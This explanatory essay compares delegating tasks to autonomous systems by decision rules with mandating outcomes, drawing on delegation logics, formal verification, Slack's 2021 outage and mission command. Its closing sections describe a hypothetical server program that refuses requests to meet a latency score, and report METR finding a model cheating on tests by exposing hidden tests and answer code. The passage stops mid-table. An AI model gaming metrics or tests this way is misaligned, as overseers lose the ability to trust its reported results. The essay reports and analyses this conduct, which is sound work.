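# Delegating and Mandating Tasks to Autonomous Systems

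## Two ways to give a system a task

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some period of time, without a person directing each step. Examples include a search-and-rescue drone and the software that keeps a data centre running. There are two basic ways to give such a system a task, and task assignment is the general term for both. Delegating, in a narrow sense, means giving the task together with decision rules, which are instructions for what to do in each kind of situation. Mandating means stating only the outcome the system must reach and letting the system choose the method. The party that gives the task is the assigner, and the party that carries it out is the assignee. Either can be a person or a system, since programs also pass tasks to other programs.

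Suppose a program manages a site's web servers, starting and stopping them as traffic changes, and each running server costs money. The site's operator could delegate the job with two rules: add a server when processor use exceeds 80% for five minutes, and remove one when it falls below 40%. These rules set no limits on visitors' waiting time or on spending. The operator could instead mandate an outcome, which is that the program answer 95% of requests within 200 milliseconds for at most 240 euros a day. Because this outcome doesn't specify processor use or require adding servers, a program that kept pages fast by storing ready-made copies of the popular ones would also satisfy it.

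### Where the pair comes from

*Interactive distributed and networked autonomous systems*, a paper on networks of such systems in changing environments, uses the two terms together. Its abstract says the distinction between delegating a system to perform a task and mandating it to do so comes from "current literature." The paper argues that these two are not enough and explores a third type of assignment, participation, in which people and systems act within a network without one simply carrying out the other's task. The abstract doesn't define delegating or mandating, or name any earlier work as the origin of the pair, so the definitions above are an interpretation. The older technical literature supports the distinction but uses other names for it.

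That literature belongs to two fields. Research on multi-agent systems studies groups of software or robotic agents that interact but make their own decisions. Autonomic computing is the design of computer systems that configure, repair and manage themselves. Some researchers, including Frances Brazier, worked in both fields. She led a group on intelligent distributed systems at VU University Amsterdam for ten years before moving to Delft University of Technology in September 2009, according to *Frances Brazier*, a profile by NLnet, the Dutch internet foundation she helped start.

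Brazier, Kephart and colleagues (2009), in *Agents and Service-Oriented Computing for Autonomic Computing*, describe the problem that led to the second field, autonomic computing. Companies' computer systems were becoming too complex for human administrators to manage, partly because each release added more settings to each component and partly because companies had come to rely on some components they didn't own. Paul Horn of IBM Research coined the field's name in 2001, by analogy with the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and digestion without conscious attention. An autonomic system reconfigures itself when somebody adds or removes machines, finds and repairs its own faults, adjusts itself to run more efficiently and protects itself against attack.

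Brazier and colleagues quote a common definition in which these systems manage themselves "given high-level objectives from administrators". This is mandating, though the definition doesn't call it that. Within the system, each element acts on its sensor data according to policies and to agreements it has negotiated with other elements. Some of these are service-level agreements, contracts that specify the quality a service must deliver. The server mandate of 95% within 200 milliseconds has the same form. A single system can therefore contain both kinds of assignment, with an administrator's objective at the top and many rules below it.

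### The difference stated formally

Let S be the set of situations the assignee can meet, and A the set of actions it can take. A policy π is a function from S to A, so it gives an action for every situation. A situation has to include some of the past, because the server rule "above 80% for five minutes" cannot be checked from a single moment.

An assigner who delegates hands over a policy or, more often, a set of rules that fixes the policy in part. Write the rules as a function ρ from C to A, where C is the subset of S that the rules cover. The assignee may then use any policy that agrees with the rules wherever they apply:

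Π(ρ) = {π : π(s) = ρ(s) for every s in C}

If C is the whole of S, exactly one policy remains and the assignee has nothing left to choose. Coverage is the share of situations arising in practice that fall inside C, or the probability P(s ∈ C) given a distribution over situations. Because coverage depends on how often situations arise, rules can omit a thousand kinds of situation and still have coverage close to 1 if those situations are rare.

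An assigner who mandates hands over a set G of acceptable end states. Let out(π, e) be the state that results when the assignee follows π and the rest of the world behaves as e. The permitted policies are then

Π(G) = {π : out(π, e) is in G for every e that may occur}

Managing servers has no natural end, so the end states here are records of whole days. G contains every day on which at least 95% of requests got an answer within 200 milliseconds and the bill was at most 240 euros. A policy in Π(G) must succeed for every e, so if traffic can rise without limit, no policy succeeds on a fixed budget and Π(G) is empty. A realistic mandate either restricts e, for instance to days with fewer than some number of visitors, or requires success only with a stated probability.

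Delegating and mandating both restrict the policies a system may follow, but they apply different tests, and a policy can pass either test and fail the other. An evaluator can check a delegated task by comparing the actions with the rules, without knowing the results, and a mandated task by looking at the results, without a record of the actions. An assigner who writes rules to get a result has already worked out, well or badly, which actions should lead to it, while one who states an outcome leaves that reasoning to the system.

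### Three earlier accounts

*A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009) distinguishes most sharply between responsibility for achieving a state of affairs and responsibility for executing an action. In its notation, S(x, A) means that agent x is responsible for achieving state A, and T(x, α) means that x is responsible for executing action α. The distinction comes from the philosopher C. L. Hamblin's study of imperatives, and Reed and Norman built the underlying logic on it in an earlier paper.

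States and actions can be hard to distinguish, because one can redescribe any action as the state in which somebody has performed it. Norman and Reed separate them in their semantics, where some possible worlds contain only descriptions of states and others only descriptions of events. A three-place relation connects a state, an event and the later state that the event leads to. They also choose not to add any axiom that leads from an action to its effects, and leave that link to whatever causal model the agent reasons with. The assigner does this reasoning when delegating a task, and the assignee does it when the task is mandated.

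A formula such as T(x, α) concerns a single action, whereas a decision rule also specifies when to act. The logic can express such a rule as a conditional. If U is the state in which processor use has exceeded 80% for five minutes, then U → T(m, add) makes the manager m responsible for adding a server if U holds. T(x, α) does not require x to perform α in person, so x may order another agent to do it. To rule that out, the assigner has to add a restriction to the instruction. Norman and Reed give one, under which the assignee must not be responsible for any other agent's responsibility for α.

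Norman and Reed's nearest equivalent to a policy is Hamblin's strategy, which assigns a deed to every possible history from a given time onward. A strategy serves an imperative if the imperative comes true in every world where the agent carries out the strategy, the same strict condition as "for every e" above. No agent can fix every future deed in advance, so Norman and Reed let it hold a partial strategy, a set of strategies that would all serve the imperative. An agent satisfies an imperative "wholeheartedly" only if, at every moment after the imperative is issued, the agent has such a partial strategy and does a deed that belongs to it.

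This condition seems to matter more for outcomes than for actions. Suppose the server-management program crashes on a quiet holiday and pages still load quickly all day. The mandated outcome occurred, but the program had no strategy for it, and an operator who looked only at the day's figures would learn nothing about the program.

The distinction between states and actions also affects what an assigner must supply. Pacheco and Santos, in a model of delegation within organisations, require the delegator to transfer all the resources the task needs. Norman and Reed object that this assumes the delegator knows what those resources are. They trace the requirement to a confusion between delegating a state, which can leave the methods unspecified, and delegating an action, which does not. The server operator, for example, can budget 240 euros without knowing what the program will spend them on.

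Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), start from the opposite assumption, that actions and results are always paired. They define a task as a pair (α, g) of an action and the goal state it produces. In their account, delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a goal also delegates at least one action that produces it, although the assigner may not know which. Delegations differ in how much of the pair the assigner specifies. In closed delegation, the assigner specifies the task completely and expects only execution. In open delegation, the assigner gives an abstract action, or just a result, and the assignee works out the rest. The paper allows any number of levels between the two.

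Norman and Reed reject the pairing, since their logic lets one agent assign a specific act to another without reference to what the act is for. The disagreement affects when a delegated task counts as done. If a server manager follows both rules perfectly but pages load slowly, it has done only part of its task if rules always come with a goal, and all of it if rules can stand alone. The narrow definition of delegating fits Norman and Reed's view. However, an assignee that receives only rules does not receive the intent, the purpose behind the task, so it cannot tell which departures from the rules would serve that purpose.

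For decision rules, the most useful part of Falcone and Castelfranchi's account is their treatment of commands of the form "if q, then do x". Even when the assigner specifies q fully, the assignee still has to test whether q holds, and they point out that this test may be a complex action that needs its own plan. The server rules have a small version of this problem, because they leave open whether 80% refers to the average over all servers or to the busiest one, and how often the program should measure it. The extreme case is the command "if it is the case, then do x", which leaves the condition itself to the assignee. They even claim that any action given to an autonomous agent involves some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt what it is doing. If they are right, pure delegating is a limiting case that no real assignment reaches.

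An assigner who gives a goal also hands over the search for a plan and sometimes the choice between plans. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this latitude the assignee's discretion. In their account, the assigner can separately decide whether to verify success itself, give that job to the assignee or a third agent, or leave success unchecked. The operator of the web servers has this choice whether giving the system rules or outcomes.

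A group at Linköping University in Sweden turned these ideas into working software for unmanned aircraft, intended for emergency services. In *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, Doherty, Heintz and Landén represent a request as Delegate(A, B, task, constraints), where A is the delegating agent, B is the contractor, and the task consists of a goal and possibly a plan for achieving it. The two forms differ mainly in whether the request includes a plan. The aircraft has little autonomy if the operator specifies a sequence of actions with many constraints, and a great deal if the operator gives only the goal and few constraints.

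Having a separate place for constraints improves on the pair of action and goal. Constraints can include limits, which are conditions the assignee must respect whatever method it chooses, such as a budget or a forbidden action. The 240 euros in the server mandate could be written as part of the goal or as a constraint. If the budget is part of the goal, the program might weigh it against speed, but if it is a constraint, the program may consider only methods that stay within it.

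Doherty and colleagues also specify what must be true before and after a task is assigned. Beforehand, A must have the goal, believe that B can carry out the task, and believe that it depends on B for it. B must also believe that it can carry out the task. Afterwards, B has the goal as its own and is committed to the plan, and both believe that B owes A the task. This basic version describes closed delegation, in which both the goal and the plan bind B. For open delegation, they replace the plan with one that B believes will reach the goal, possibly under different constraints. A must still agree that the new plan is viable, with the details depending on how much autonomy A allows. Their open delegation is therefore slightly narrower than mandating in the strict sense, where the assignee owes the assigner a result but doesn't have to show the method in advance.

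The server task is written as follows in the three notations, where m is the program, U is high processor use (as before), and L is processor use below 40%.

| Account | The task given by rules | The task given by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and Reed | U → T(m, add) and L → T(m, remove) | S(m, 95% within 200 ms) and S(m, cost at most 240 euros a day) |
| Falcone and Castelfranchi | (α, g) with α specified in full | (α, g) with only g specified |
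| Doherty and colleagues | Delegate(operator, m, goal and plan, constraints), with the two rules as the plan | Delegate(operator, m, goal, constraints), with the budget as a constraint |

### Other meanings of the two words

Norman and Reed use "delegation" for both states and actions, Falcone and Castelfranchi for both closed and open tasks, and Doherty and colleagues for every way of filling in their formula. None of them limits the word to giving rules. Most other writers on the subject don't either, so "delegation" in the wider literature usually means task assignment in general, and a claim about its benefits or dangers may apply to either form or both.

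Some authors use "delegation" to mean something other than a form of instruction. *Delegation as a communicative act* analyses delegation through the delegating agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. In work on digital identity and security, delegation often means passing on authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, describes how a delegated actor typically receives only part of the delegating party's authority. A system's authority can differ from its instructions. The server manager, for example, might hold credentials that allow it to start a hundred machines at once, while its rules require it to add them one at a time.

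"Mandate" is the more likely of the two words to mislead, because in ordinary English it often means an authorization. A direct-debit mandate permits a company to take money from a customer's bank account without setting an outcome the company must reach. As a verb, "mandate" can also mean "require". When Doherty and colleagues write that a robot should not violate the degree of autonomy "mandated by a human operator", the operator is mandating a limit on the robot's freedom, which is nearly the opposite of leaving the method open.

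## The case for prescribing the decision rules, and where it fails

An assigner who fixes the decision rules can know in advance what the system will do. Anyone who can read the server rules and has the same processor-use figures as the program can predict its next step, and can later audit it by comparing its log with the rules. They do not need to know how the program works inside to do either.

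Rules also let the operator settle value judgements in advance. Servers cost money and delays make visitors wait, so choosing a threshold of 80% rather than 60% means deciding how much to spend to reduce delays. The operator makes that decision once, and the program doesn't remake it while running. Writing the rule down also makes it harder for the operator to ask for something dishonest without saying so openly.

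*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes DAISY, a proof-of-concept system for sorting patients in emergency departments, which its designers developed with clinicians and patients from an English hospital trust. Clinicians wrote the rules, which the system applies to vital signs, demographic details, reported symptoms and the part of the body affected. It then suggests diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals. The designers made its reasoning visible so that clinicians could compare it with their own.

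Some engineers have turned these advantages into design advice. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 collection of verification "recipes", recommends giving a system's main decisions to symbolic components, which reason with explicit facts and rules, so that people can verify the choices. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) makes a similar case for putting a vehicle's high-level decisions in a single component and leaving fast reactions to others. Engineers can then analyse decision-making and responsibility in one place.

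### What a proof about rules establishes

Formal verification is a mathematical check that a system, or a description of it, has a stated property. Ordinary testing tries only some cases, while a model checker explores every possible run of a program or a model of it, so it can find failures that nobody thought to test for.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply model checking to the part of an autonomous system that makes the decisions. This part is an agent with beliefs, goals and plans. The plans are rules that a programmer wrote in advance, each giving the actions to take under certain goals and beliefs. The researchers first work out everything the agent could perceive. The model checker then runs the agent on all combinations of these perceptions, however unlikely, and tests whether a given property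 always holds. One such property, for a robot searching collapsed buildings, is that if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it will eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them.

The word "believes" limits what this proves. A conventional safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent never believes that something bad happens, because they consider it impossible to verify a system exhaustively together with its environment. Their guarantees therefore cover the agent's decisions but not the effects of those decisions. A robot with a broken sensor could drive past every trapped person in the building and still satisfy the property about freeing them, since it would never believe it had found one. Likewise, a model checker could prove that the server manager removes a server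 whenever it believes processor use is below 40%. That would be useful to know if the code were long, but it wouldn't show that pages load quickly.

Inferring a system's effects from its decisions requires assumptions about the world. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on systems in which software controls physical equipment, and extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. In their account, a guarantee that researchers have proved for a model holds for the real system only if the assumptions hold there too. When they labelled the assumptions by subject, modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels and sensing and perception together for only 8.5%, although a machine that misses an obstacle can cause an accident even when the proof is correct. Li and colleagues think many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. If an analysis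 leaves that assumption unstated, a user can't tell when to stop relying on its proof.

A proof also can't establish that its specification is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that it conforms to its specification. The proof depends on that specification and on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code. The paper argues that as machines do more of the checking, people's remaining work is increasingly to judge whether the specification is right. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs against a problem statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement describes the intended problem.

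*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours once their complexity (roughly, the length of their shortest full description) passes a threshold. This seems less damaging to delegating than it sounds, because the claim concerns a checker that has to approve every valid decision, however complex. An assigner with a finite set of rules needs a proof about those rules only.

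### When the server rule defeats its purpose

Suppose ten web servers share 600 requests a second. Each server has 30 workers, and each worker handles one request at a time. A request takes 50 milliseconds, 10 using the processor and 40 waiting for the database. Each server therefore handles 60 requests a second, with its processor busy 60% of the time and about three workers occupied, so neither of the operator's rules applies.

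Now a fault in the database makes each request take one second, though it still uses the processor for only 10 milliseconds. With 30 workers, each server can finish 30 requests a second, so its processor use drops to 30%. Requests arrive twice as fast as the servers can finish them, so the queue grows by 300 a second. The program removes a server because processor use is below 40%. The remaining nine finish 270 requests a second, and the queue grows by 330 a second.

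Normally, removing a server moves its work to the others, their processor use rises, and the removal rule soon stops applying. Here, every worker on the remaining servers is already occupied, so processor use stays at 30% however many servers the program removes. Users wait longer with each removal, but an auditor comparing the log with the rules would find that the program had followed every rule.

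Something similar happened at the messaging company Slack on 4 January 2021. Slack scaled its web servers on two signals, processor use and the share of worker threads in use. When part of its cloud provider's network became overloaded and began dropping data, the threads spent more time waiting, processor use fell, and the automatic system removed servers. Surfing Complexity's *Slack's Jan 2021 outage* (2021) describes the same sequence. The network fault started the outage, and the system removed only a moderate number of servers, but it did so when Slack needed the capacity. The removals also disconnected engineers who were logged in to those servers to investigate the problem.

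Processor use was a reasonable thing to measure. Slack calls it a useful scaling signal almost everywhere, and low use usually means spare capacity. But the rule didn't state that assumption, so nothing in it prompted a program to check whether the assumption held. Including the reason for the rule might have helped, if the program could use it.

### Gaps and conflicts

The rules covered the slow database, but rules can also leave situations out. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, and each further condition doubles the number. A short list of rules can still cover them all, because a rule that mentions only three of the 20 conditions covers 2¹⁷ = 131,072 situations, an eighth of the total, and a final rule of "otherwise, do nothing" covers the rest.

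Defenders can respond to gaps in the rules by adding a safe default, as engineers already do. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone designed to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as loss of signal. Slack's load balancers, which distribute requests among its servers, have a "panic mode" that uses all the servers when many of them fail their health checks. This mode helped restore Slack's service.

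Somebody still has to choose a default action that is tolerable in situations nobody has thought of. For the server manager, doing nothing is harmless on a quiet night but harmful during a rush. A default also doesn't help when a rule applies but gives the wrong action. "Otherwise, do nothing" wouldn't have prevented any of the removals in the database example, because the removal rule applied each time.

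Rules can also conflict. If two rules apply in the same situation and require different actions, ρ assigns two actions to that situation and is no longer a function. During the outage, Slack's two signals led to opposite actions in quick succession. Low processor use first led the system to remove servers, and busy workers then led it to add more. It tried to add 1,200 between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. In another incident, during the pandemic lockdowns, slow database requests kept workers occupied, and Slack's system increased the number of servers by 75%. The same kind of delay can thus lead the system to remove servers under one rule and add them under the other.

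The usual remedy is an order of priority, such as "adding servers takes precedence over removing them". A model checker can search for situations in which the conditions for both rules hold, so that the assigner can settle the order before the system runs. But the top-ranked rule can still be wrong. At Slack, the service that set up new servers depended on the same failing network. It received so many requests at once that it hit a limit on open files and a quota at the cloud provider, and most of the new servers never went into use. The broken servers counted towards a preset maximum, so the system reached that limit too. An order of priority would not have prevented any of this, and it probably wouldn't have prevented the first removals either, because they came before busy workers triggered the rule for adding servers.

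Traffic rules are a harder case. Farrell and colleagues describe research on driverless cars, including "moral traffic agents" meant to resolve conflicts involving ambiguous rules, competing goals and hazards. If a car resolves such a conflict itself, the assigner has delegated part of the decision.

### Changed conditions and skills that resist rules

Even good rules can go out of date. Slack's own servers had handled the return from the holidays in previous years. As the company grew, it moved from a single cloud account towards separate networks joined by gateways that the cloud provider managed. On the first working Monday of 2021, traffic rose overnight from its lowest point of the year to nearly its highest, and one of the gateways didn't expand fast enough.

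Defenders can answer that people revise rules, and that a written rule is easier to correct than learned behaviour because someone can find the line that caused the problem. Slack, for example, said it would re-evaluate its scaling settings. The method of Dennis and colleagues keeps assumptions about the environment separate from the agent's program, so engineers can change the assumptions without rewriting the agent. Li and colleagues also point out that some assumptions can be tested while a system is running, such as the assumption that the data it receives resemble the data its designers used.

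Without such tests, though, the first sign that a rule is out of date is likely to be a failure. If the server rules had allowed a removal only when processor use and worker use were both low, they would have prevented every removal in the database example. But that revision is much easier to think of after the database has slowed down.

Some skills are hard to put into rules. Most people can tell a fire from a sunset reflected in a window, but few could write rules that would let a camera system do the same. Farrell and colleagues describe a firefighting drone that uses vision software to find the fire, and an underwater vehicle that uses neural networks to interpret sonar. They call the choice a compromise, because symbolic systems are often easier to verify and learned ones typically scale better. Proofs run into the same difficulty. *AutoAssumption* notes that a proof can show that an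 algorithm uses less memory, but researchers have to measure the quality of a language model's answers, because it depends on statistics of the data that they don't fully understand.

An assigner can still keep the rules and leave recognition to another component. For example, a learned component could identify the fire while rules decide what the drone does next. In a similar design by Dennis and colleagues, one component turns continuous sensor readings into the discrete facts that the agent reasons about. The rules remain checkable, but a rule beginning "if there is a fire" is only as reliable as the component that recognises fires.

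The defenders' other reply is to refer difficult cases to a person, as DAISY does by leaving the final judgement to a clinician. This is their most flexible reply because it also works when rules are missing, conflicting or outdated. Slack's engineers, for instance, switched off the automatic removals during the outage.

However, referring decisions to a person works poorly for many autonomous systems. Dennis and colleagues say such systems are most clearly needed in remote or dangerous places where people can't exercise direct control, and for tasks too fast or complex for a human. In those conditions, people are least able to step in. A robotics challenge run by the French army, which Farrell and colleagues include among their cases, leaves open how to guarantee that a robot will find its own way back after losing communication. Such a robot needs a default because it can't refer the decision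 to anyone. Slack's engineers could at least intervene, but the network fault had also made their monitoring dashboards unavailable.

### Automated or autonomous

Pure delegation also faces a conceptual objection. If the rules determine every action, the system has nothing left to decide, so it may be automated without being autonomous. A task delegated this way would then not be assigned to an autonomous system.

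The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, takes this position in a passage that Casanovas and Noriega (2026) quote in full in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*. The Board classes systems under "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations" as automated. An autonomous system must be able to devise and choose between courses of action to reach its goals, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The Board adds that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so it sometimes speaks of autonomous capabilities instead. MCDC's *Policy Guidance*, a multinational defence paper, similarly distinguishes automatic functioning, which needs fixed inputs, rules and defined outputs, from autonomous functioning, which lets a system reach its goals in unpredictable surroundings.

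British military doctrine once used a much stricter definition of autonomy. According to Drone Wars UK (2011), it reserved "autonomous" for machines with a human level of situational understanding, and called a drone that flew its whole mission without human intervention "fully automated". Under that definition, hardly any system given a task would count as autonomous, whether the assigner specified rules or an outcome.

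The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain. Autonomy is one element of that definition, but the law firm Wiggin quotes the guidelines as requiring only "some reasonable degree of independence of action". Simple programs fall outside the Act mainly because they don't infer how to produce their outputs, as an AI system must. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) notes that the definition shouldn't cover systems based on rules defined solely by people to carry out operations automatically. A rule-bound program could therefore count as autonomous and still not be an AI system.

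This legal boundary doesn't match the one between delegating and mandating. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) lists chess programs based solely on minimax among the excluded systems. Minimax searches possible moves and replies and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's strongest play. Nobody writes down a move for each position, so such a program is closer to having a mandate than to having a set of decision rules. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticises the guidelines for lacking a clear logic and for repeating the Act's contradictions about rules written by people.

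Part of the disagreement comes from using "autonomy" for several properties. Casanovas and Noriega cite an analysis by Sartor and Omicini that separates a system's independence in carrying out a task from its cognitive skill and from its internal architecture, including whether it represents goals and finds means to reach them. A system can have one of these without the others. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz illustrate this with a thermostat that turns an air conditioner on when a room is at or above a set temperature and off otherwise. They define behaviour potential as the set of all paths the system can produce, success potential as the subset that reach the goal in time, and fulfilment as the size of the success potential divided by the size of the behaviour potential. With a powerful enough air conditioner and enough time, the thermostat's fulfilment is 1, so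 it needs no human help, but its behaviour potential is small.

Behaviour potential doesn't measure choice, though, because a fixed policy can produce many different paths in a varied environment. The number of policies the rules allow is a more direct measure. If k actions are possible in each situation and the rules leave n situations uncovered, kⁿ policies agree with the rules. With two actions and ten uncovered situations, there are 1,024 such policies, even if the rules cover the other 1,048,566 situations.

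We can't tell from the count alone how much choice is enough, because the ten situations might never arise, or both actions might have the same result. A more useful threshold is that the system must sometimes face a situation where the rules allow at least two actions, the difference matters to the assigner, and the system chooses based on what it knows. By this test, the original server rules can leave room for autonomy. They don't cover processor use between 40% and 80%, and a capable program might use that freedom to store copies of popular pages. Adding "otherwise, do nothing" completes the rules but removes that freedom, so the program becomes merely automated.

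The objection therefore holds for a complete set of rules with no deviations allowed. It applies less clearly to rules in practice, especially if Falcone and Castelfranchi are right that carrying out any action leaves something undecided. The Defense Science Board's wording also conflates what a system can do with what its assigner permits. A program that can plan for itself doesn't lose that ability when an operator gives it a rigid checklist, but it can't use it on that task. This may be an advantage for an assigner who mainly wants predictable behaviour.

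## The case for specifying only the outcome, and where it fails

Predictable behaviour is less useful when the assigner doesn't know which actions will work. The operator of the web servers wrote rules about processor use, but the rules failed when the database was slow. A mandate to keep pages fast would not have required the operator to foresee that fault.

Doubling the servers from 10 to 20 would have stopped the queue from growing, but every page would still have taken at least a second, five times the limit in the mandate. A program working to that mandate would have had to try something else, such as serving stored copies of popular pages, which doesn't require the database. The operator never mentioned stored copies and may not have known they would help.

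An assignee with a mandate can choose what to do after seeing the situation, whereas an assigner has to write rules beforehand. How much this helps depends on how well the assignee reads the situation. Suppose slow pages come from heavy traffic 70% of the time and from the database 30% of the time, and each cause has its own remedy. A rule that always applies the traffic remedy works 70% of the time. A program that diagnoses the cause does better only if its diagnosis is right more than 70% of the time. The operator could also write one rule per cause, but only for the causes they thought of in advance.

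Outcomes also tend to outlast rules. The company may need to change a threshold for processor use whenever it buys different machines, but visitors will still want fast pages.

The strongest argument for mandating may be that other people and systems find methods the assigner would never have written down. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. The task and hardware are fixed, and only the training method may change. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so nobody could have listed the successful steps at the start.

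METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave six models the same task, starting from an already fast version and with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

Mandating also needs assignees that can work alone, and for some tasks they now exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users, so an assigner would want to know the rate for the particular job.

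### Mission command

Mission command is probably the most developed human practice of mandating. It arose in the 19th-century Prussian army and later became known as *Auftragstaktik*, from the German word for a task or mission. A superior's order states the objective, the intent behind it, the forces available and any essential constraints, such as a deadline or a boundary. The subordinate chooses the method, such as the formation, route and pace of the advance. If the situation changes, the subordinate should adapt without waiting for new orders.

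Prussian officers justified specifying only the outcome by arguing that war involves too much chance for anyone to control it in detail. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force. He also believed it was wrong for an officer to wait for orders when nobody was in a position to give them.

A modern example is a Swedish-led battalion in the United Nations force in Bosnia in the 1990s. It had clear orders to protect civilians, but the UN had also imposed conflicting rules on when troops could fight. The battalion's commanders disregarded orders that conflicted with the purpose of the mission. A supporter of mandating can point to the civilians they were there to protect, while a critic can point out that the UN had written its rules on fighting to restrict its troops, and lost that control.

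The practice relies on subordinates understanding the superior's aim well enough to act on it when the order no longer fits. The historian Jörg Muth argues that this required a new type of officer, and that the Prussian and German armies reformed officer education accordingly. In Werner Widder's account of the German practice, the leader on the spot judges whether an order still fits the circumstances, and must justify any departure from it afterwards. The historian Marco Sigg finds that, even with this preparation, only a thin line separates acting within the superior's intent from exceeding one's remit.

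Historians also doubt that the German army practised mission command consistently. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles attacked early on his own initiative and nearly lost the battle before another Prussian army arrived. Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that independent action was the exception at the tactical level. Better communications let senior commanders supervise subordinates closely. A German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at about 5%.

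Modern armies that endorse the idea have trouble with it too. A 2020 study of Swedish company commanders found little tolerance for failure, and a 2025 study of senior NATO officers found that commanders interpreted the written doctrine differently.

German military success is therefore weak evidence for mandating, because the units mostly followed orders and their officers' training could explain much of what they achieved. Mission command also specifies more than the outcome, because it gives the subordinate the intent and some constraints. It does suggest that local knowledge matters most when communication is poor. Between the wars, German military journals debated whether radio had reduced the need for independence, and the same question applies to machines. An operator with live video from a drone needs the drone's judgement less than one who loses contact with it for an hour.

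### When the stated outcome isn't the intended one

An assigner has a set of acceptable results in mind, G*, and writes down a set G. If G leaves out acceptable results, the assignee may waste money or give up on a job it could have done well enough. Including unacceptable results in G is usually worse, because the assignee can then produce one of them and still meet the standard the assigner wrote.

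The server mandate has this fault because it sets a time limit for 95% of requests and none for the other 5%. On a day with a million requests, 50,000 of them could take a minute each. Most visitors would hardly notice if those requests were scattered at random. But suppose the payment page is the slowest part of the site and receives 4% of the requests. The cheapest way to meet the mandate may be to leave that page slow and spend the money on the rest. The daily reports would then accurately show the site meeting its target while customers gave up trying to pay.

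Under the mandate, a high share of fast pages counts as a sign of good service, just as low processor use counted as a sign of spare capacity under the removal rule. A rule usually fails when outside events produce a situation its author didn't expect. A system with a mandate can produce that situation itself, because it searches for easy ways to satisfy the wording. A system that searches better will more easily find both useful methods and gaps in the wording.

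A good human subordinate would often notice that the payment page matters and fix it anyway. AI models seem to do this inconsistently. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, says developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers, almost to a fault sometimes". The article adds that imprecise directives can therefore have unintended consequences.

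The newsletter writer thezvi makes a harsher complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks the model solves very hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though he also reports that most feedback on the model was negative.

### Meeting the measure without the outcome

The assigner usually judges even a well-stated outcome by a measurement, and an assignee can sometimes change the measurement without producing the outcome. Suppose the site receives 1,000 requests. It answers 900 of them in 100 milliseconds each and the other 100, which are complicated searches, in 900 milliseconds each. This means 90% of requests are answered in under 200 milliseconds, below the required 95%. To reach the target honestly, the program has to bring at least 50 of the searches under 200 milliseconds.

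It could instead refuse all 100 searches immediately. An error message takes only a few milliseconds to send, so if the monitoring software counts it as an answer, the score is 1,000 out of 1,000. If the software excludes refused requests, the score is 900 out of 900. Either way the score is 100%, but 100 users get no results when they would otherwise have had them in under a second. The bill probably falls too, since the searches were the heaviest work.

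The program can reach 95% without refusing them all. If error messages count as answers, it only has to refuse 50 searches. If refusals are left out of the count, it has to refuse 53, because 900 out of 947 is just over 95%.

Whether the mandate or the monitor is at fault depends on what the operator meant by "answer". If the operator's definition includes error messages, the operator has misstated the outcome and should rewrite it. If the operator meant a page with the requested results, the mandate is fine and the monitor is measuring the wrong thing. Refusing requests can also be good engineering, because during a severe overload, turning some users away may be the only way to serve anyone. The operator can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

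Tests of AI models have run into this problem on a larger scale. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

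| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
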